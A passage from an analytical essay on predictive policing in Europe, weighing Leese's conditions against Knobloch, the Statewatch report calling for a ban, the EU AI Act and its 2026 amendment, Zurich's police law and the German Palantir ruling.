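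Leese wants police forces to make clear to patrols that risk does not mean crime is certain, and to get officers to reflect on how this knowledge affects them. This seems too weak for something he considers a severe violation. Officers who admit to a stereotype so freely may not give it up after a briefing. A police force could instead forbid its officers to use an alert as a reason for a check, require them to record their actual reason, and compare checks inside and outside the areas under alert.

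### The causes of crime

The seventh condition is that predictive policing should complement long-term work on the causes of crime and never replace it. A burglary forecast does not explain why people commit burglaries. Police who rely heavily on predictive policing will tend to concentrate on crimes that form a pattern and that a patrol can deter. Egbert and Leese note that white-collar crime may get less attention as a result. Leese also saw pressure on forces to make the most of the software once they had paid for it and politicians and the press had taken an interest.

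Leese concedes that the causes of crime are often outside the scope of police work. He advises preserving community engagement and debates about social reform, which few police chiefs would openly oppose. But programmes can shrink without anyone deciding to replace them. Each alert in Stuttgart took dozens of hours of police work, and unless officers would otherwise have been idle, those hours came from other work. A force could check for this by comparing the time it spends on community work before and after introducing the software, but Leese doesn't suggest doing so.

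### Checks from outside the police

The 2020 brief names no outside auditor, no legal remedy for people the police stop because of a forecast, and no result that should end a programme. A police chief could sincerely claim to follow all seven conditions, and nobody else would be able to dispute the claim.

Leese's 2022 article, *Digital Data and Algorithms in Law Enforcement*, changed little of this advice but regrouped it under five headings: the nature of data, transparency, automation and human control, decision-making and automation bias, and strategic and societal implications. It is a pity that the communication of risk and the behaviour of patrols no longer have their own headings, because the same mistakes could do more damage with some of the other tools the article covers. Like a prediction, a face-recognition match is only a possibility, but it points to a particular person, and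 an officer who treats it as evidence may arrest the wrong one. Linked databases can spread an error well beyond the police force that made it.

Leese comes closer to recommending outside scrutiny in his 2025 chapter. He writes that democratic societies hold public authorities accountable through audits or hearings, particularly when their decisions have caused unjustified harm. But he asks only for internal policy and for oversight that keeps the authorities in control of their technology. The police would oversee the software, and the chapter does not say who should oversee the police. The stewardship unit he proposed in 2026 would also be internal.

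A legal remedy would be difficult to design. Gatti explains in *‘Crime before it happens’* that the usual right to have a human review an automated decision depends on somebody receiving a formal decision they can contest. A crime forecast goes only to the police, so the person they stop has no decision to appeal and may never learn that there was an alert. A court or complaints body could examine the matter only if the police had recorded the alert with the stop.

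A rule for ending a programme would be simpler. According to Egbert and Leese, forces that had bought PRECOBS felt they had to show they had spent taxpayers' money well, and they found the software harder to give up because they had changed their routines for it. A police force should therefore decide before buying the software what would count as failure, such as no measurable drop in burglary after a set number of alerts, or a rise in unjustified checks.

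In France, the campaign group La Quadrature du Net (2025) found that the systems it examined lacked evaluation, oversight and transparency, and concluded that the country should ban them.

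## Regulate or ban: the European debate

At the end of the 2020 brief, Leese wrote that society has a strong interest in both capable police and civil liberties. He set conditions for police use of prediction but did not call for a ban on any kind of tool. Others in Europe have sought bans, but they disagree about which tools to prohibit.

### Forecasts about places only

Two years before the brief, Knobloch (2018), in *Vor die Lage kommen*, came to a similar view of German burglary forecasts. He wrote the paper for Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a Berlin think tank, after a workshop with developers, academics, civil society groups and officials from four of the six German states then using prediction software. He found that the software did not infringe civil rights, because it used data about places rather than people, and that its effect on crime could hardly be proved.

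Knobloch still thought the tools worth developing, mainly because a force that wants forecasts has to state its aims and examine how it records crime. In one state, the system for recording burglaries gave officers more than a hundred ways of breaking in to choose from, and fixing this would be a real gain. Knobloch also advised forces to count such indirect gains among their main aims, partly to prevent disappointment. This advice is risky because a programme with enough aims can almost always be called a success.

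In other respects he was stricter than Leese. He wanted politicians and the public, ahead of the police, to decide what the software was for and to say in advance what it must never become, such as a tool for person-based prediction. He wanted people from the districts most likely to be affected to take part from the start. He also suggested requiring manufacturers to test their products for discrimination and document the results, as makers of aircraft autopilots do for safety.

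Knobloch thought place data could cause harm. PredPol's makers had advertised that their program could not violate civil rights because it used no personal data, a claim he called untenable. He warned that heavy patrols could lower property prices and change who lives in a district. But he saw the greatest danger in combining surveillance techniques and merging databases. He pointed to Hesse, which had its own burglary software and had just signed a contract with Palantir, an American data analysis company.

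### The case for prohibition

Ferris and Lyall (2025), in *New Technology, Old Injustice*, want the police to stop using all such systems. They wrote the report for Statewatch, a British civil liberties charity, and drew on research by partner groups in Belgium, France, Germany and Spain. Like Leese, they worry that biased police records send officers back to the same people. But they do not think better data management or greater accuracy would solve the problem, because an accurate system would still reproduce the discrimination in its data.

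Some of their most serious examples concern individuals. Since 2017, Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office has used a tool called RADAR-iTE to assess about 800 people from what it calls the Islamist spectrum. Assessors answer questions about each person, including whether they have a job or are a loner, without meeting them. The possible consequences include surveillance, deportation and preventive detention, which can last for months. Knobloch had written in 2018 that Germany used no person-based systems, so he either missed this one or did not count it as prediction software.

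Spain's national police used VeriPol to detect false robbery reports. It was trained on reports that an officer had sorted into true and false, although some of the cases were unresolved, so it learned what the officer believed. The police reportedly stopped using it by March 2025, and the interior ministry said it lacked validity in court.

Ferris and Lyall also have evidence against place-based tools. The Spanish police's patrol planning software divided Madrid's residents by nationality and calculated how much patrol time each group should get. In France, a source told La Quadrature du Net that officers had used the hotspots from a program called PAVED to persuade prosecutors to authorise identity and vehicle checks. This is only one source, but it describes what Leese warns against in his sixth condition, except that here a prosecutor also approved the checks.

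Ferris and Lyall's Berlin example is less relevant to forecasting software. The police there classify certain places as "affected by crime", partly from statistics, and may then check people in those places without concrete suspicion. A residents' group says that the checks around Görlitzer Park fall almost entirely on Black people and other minorities. The power to check people without suspicion may explain this as well as any statistical calculation does. Ferris and Lyall do not compare police checks with and without the software, so it is hard to tell how much of the discrimination they describe comes from the tools.

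They call for a ban on all uses of AI and algorithms in law enforcement and criminal justice. Taken literally, the ban would cover computer searches for matching fingerprints. Until there is a ban, they want rigorous testing before use, a public register of systems, notice to anyone affected by a result, and a way to challenge it. These demands are easier to defend than a ban, and they would fill the largest gap in Leese's advice, which is the lack of any check from outside the police.

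### What the AI Act prohibits

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, four months after Leese's brief, and the EU adopted it in 2024. Article 5(1)(d), in force since February 2025, bans AI systems that assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. The Act's preamble lists nationality, place of residence, number of children, debt and type of car among the characteristics that are not enough for such a prediction.

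The ban has two main gaps. The first is the word "solely", since a system that also considers other evidence may fall outside the ban. The second is an explicit exception for systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime. Ferris and Lyall think this exception makes the ban meaningless, because the police can always say that a human makes the final assessment. But the exception also requires the assessment to be based already on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity. An officer who merely approves a score would not meet that requirement, so the word "solely" looks like the bigger gap.

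The ban does not cover forecasts about places. The article refers only to natural persons, and Ferris and Lyall report that the Commission's guidelines exclude place-based tools from the ban. The guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice could decide otherwise. As worded, the ban could also apply to a program that rated a person as likely to offend merely because they lived in a high-risk area.

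Some police software may not legally count as AI. The Act covers systems that infer from their input how to produce a result, and Ferris and Lyall note that most police systems in use rely on ordinary statistics. The original PRECOBS, with its fixed criteria, might not qualify. SKALA probably would, because it learns decision trees from data. According to Knobloch, its developers also tried a neural network, found no notable advantage and kept the trees because they were easier to follow. This choice was in line with Leese's second condition, although no AI law required it.

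### Leese's conditions and the legal duties

The AI Act permits some police systems but classes them as high-risk. These include systems that assess a person's risk of offending without relying solely on profiling, and systems that assess a person's risk of becoming a victim. The high-risk list does not include forecasts about places. The table compares the duties for high-risk systems with Leese's conditions.

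| Leese's condition | Nearest duty for high-risk systems |
|---|---|
| Treat data as partial and control their quality | Training data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and developers must examine them for bias |
| Keep the software transparent | Developers must document the system and explain to the police how to interpret its results |
| Rule out full automation | People must be able to oversee the system and stop it |
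| Let humans decide and override | Overseers must be able to disregard a result and must know about automation bias |
| Present risk as only a possibility | Developers must state how accurate the system is, but no rule covers what patrols are told |
| Make patrols aware of how forecasts affect them | The police must assess the risks to fundamental rights before first use, but no rule covers patrol briefings |
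| Do not replace work on the causes of crime | None |

The first four conditions therefore have close counterparts in law, while those about patrols and the causes of crime remain mostly advice. The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply to burglary maps, so for these maps nearly everything Leese asks for remains voluntary under the Act. The EU's older data protection rules for the police prohibit decisions with serious consequences for a person that rest solely on automated processing, unless a law allows them and provides safeguards. But a burglary alert seldom leads directly to a decision about a particular person.

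The Act goes further than Leese by requiring an authority outside the police to supervise high-risk police systems, but its transparency rules are weaker. The police must register these systems in a part of the EU database that the public cannot see. A person may request an explanation of a decision that a high-risk system has influenced. Ferris and Lyall argue that exemptions for law enforcement leave effectively no transparency, but the exemption they cite is in a different article from the right to an explanation. Other laws may still restrict that right.

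These duties will also start later than planned, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published on 24 July 2026, amended the Act. According to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, the rules for the listed high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027. The original date was 2 August 2026. The law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* includes law enforcement among the areas affected by the delay. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that a grace period remains, which gives some systems already on the market more time. The amendment left the ban on individual crime prediction in place and added bans on AI systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material.

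### Switzerland and the Zurich police law

The AI Act does not bind a Swiss police force that uses software in Switzerland. It applies to companies that sell AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based, as the scope article in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Swiss forces may therefore benefit if a German vendor improves a product for its EU customers. Their obligations come from the Federal Constitution, the European Convention on Human Rights, and cantonal laws on policing and data protection. The Constitution requires restrictions on fundamental rights to have a legal basis and be proportionate.

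In March 2026 the Zurich cantonal parliament passed a revised police law by 117 votes to 57. The law allows police to use AI, investigate online and exchange data with other police forces (inside-it.ch, *Beschwerde gegen KI im Zürcher Polizeigesetz*, 2026). The cantonal government said it wanted better prevention and a more efficient fight against violence, sexual offences, extremism and terrorism.

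In August, several organisations and left-wing parties, including the digital rights group Digitale Gesellschaft, challenged the law before the Federal Supreme Court. In *«Minority Report» in Zürich* (2026), the group objects that opaque AI systems would combine sensitive personal data from different sources and derive probabilities about people. The complainants also object that the police could retrieve other authorities' data automatically, without first checking whether each retrieval was necessary. The data could include biometric records and information about victims or people placed in psychiatric care against their will. The complainants want the law to specify who may see which data and for what purpose.

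Leese's seven conditions do not settle this dispute. Under the first, police should doubt the quality of their data, but none of the seven limits which data they may combine. This mattered little for burglary maps, which needed only a few facts about each burglary. But police could meet all seven conditions with a system that combines health, biometric and police records, and still intrude deeply into people's lives.

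Swiss police had used person-based tools well before the new law. In *Swiss police automated crime predictions but has little to show for it*, Kayser-Bril (2020) reported for AlgorithmWatch that six cantons, including Zurich, were using a German program called Dyrias in 2020 to predict whether someone would attack their partner. Officers answered 39 yes-or-no questions about a suspect, and the program gave a score from 1 to 5.

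The vendor of Dyrias said that the program identified eight out of ten potentially dangerous people. Another study found that six out of ten people it flagged were harmless, which the vendor disputed. Both figures could be true. If 50 of 1,000 suspects would go on to attack their partner and the program flags 40 of them, it has found eight out of ten. If it also flags 60 harmless people, six out of ten of those flagged are harmless. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the police do next. Talking to all 100 might be reasonable, but detaining them would not be.

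EU law would probably treat a tool like Dyrias as high-risk rather than ban it, if the tool counted as AI at all. Leese's fifth condition would be useful here, since an officer who sees a score of 5 should know how often such scores are wrong.

### Automated data analysis in Germany

The German dispute is about software that searches and links police records. Hesse's version, hessenDATA, uses Palantir's Gotham. Ferris and Lyall report that it can show where a person lives, when and where the police have stopped them, and any arrests. The police can use it to decide whom to look at before a crime happens, but it does not have to produce a risk score, so it is not always prediction in the strict sense.

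In February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down Hamburg's provision allowing such analysis and gave Hesse until the end of September to replace its own. The judges held that linking records can produce new and sensitive knowledge about people, including some who have done nothing wrong, but they did not reject the software as such. How serious this is depends on the data and the methods. If a law sets few limits on either, the police may use the analysis only when there is a sufficiently specific danger to something especially important, such as life or liberty. Lawmakers who want to allow it earlier must restrict the data and methods in the law itself.

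According to Ferris and Lyall, the Hesse police had classed about 12,000 of 14,000 hessenDATA queries a year as preventive measures against crime. The judges found the legal threshold for this purpose too low. Ferris and Lyall also quote a police source who recalled "a groan" when colleagues realised how much a court ruling no longer allowed.

Such software continued to spread after the ruling, and by 2025 three German states were using Palantir's systems. In *KI für alle*, a critical article in a civil liberties journal, Jennissen (2026) writes that the federal government and many states are greatly expanding police powers through new laws centred on AI. He sees plans to monitor public spaces and turn the internet into a police database.

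Human control also works differently with this kind of software. A PRECOBS operator could reject an alert, but a search that links a suspect to ten other people may not give an officer any recommendation to reject. Trapp (2026), in *Die Vermessung des Verdachts*, asks what changes when software increasingly helps decide what the state sees. A right to override the software does little to address this problem, because officers cannot easily question a connection they were never shown.

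### Where the positions differ

Leese relies on police forces to supervise themselves, but Ferris and Lyall cite a figure that casts doubt on this approach. In Spain, a system called VioGén estimates the risk of further violence to women who have reported abuse, and officers follow its rating in 95% of cases. This could mean that the ratings are usually sensible or that officers rarely question them. Unless someone checks which it is, a human decision adds little protection. The AI Act partly resembles Leese's approach, because developers of most high-risk police systems assess their own compliance, but an outside authority can then investigate. The German court ruling suggests that outside limits can change what police do, although it took a lawsuit to obtain them.

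VioGén also makes a complete ban harder to defend, because an extreme rating can bring a victim police protection at home. Ferris and Lyall object that the system relies on officers' versions of what women have said and misses women who never report abuse. These are good reasons to improve it, but under a ban officers would still rank the same cases from the same reports, using their own judgement.

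Knobloch and the AI Act treat forecasts about places as milder than forecasts about people, while Ferris and Lyall want to ban both. Ferris and Lyall cite Amnesty International's finding that the areas of London where software predicted serious violence largely matched those with more deprived Black and Asian residents. This shows who would face extra checks, though it doesn't prove that the forecasts were wrong. Person-based tools can do more harm to any one individual, as the detentions linked to RADAR-iTE show, but place-based tools can impose a smaller burden on far more people, who are unlikely to know about the forecast. It makes sense to regulate person-based tools more strictly, but not to leave place-based tools almost unregulated.

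The last disagreement is about the burden of proof. Knobloch was willing to continue without proof that the software reduced burglary, as long as it brought other benefits. Ferris and Lyall regard the risk of discrimination as reason enough to stop. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate but does not require evidence that they reduce crime. German and Swiss constitutional law comes closer to requiring a benefit, because a measure that restricts fundamental rights must be suitable for its purpose. But courts usually accept that a measure might help, and a police force should want much stronger evidence before paying for one.
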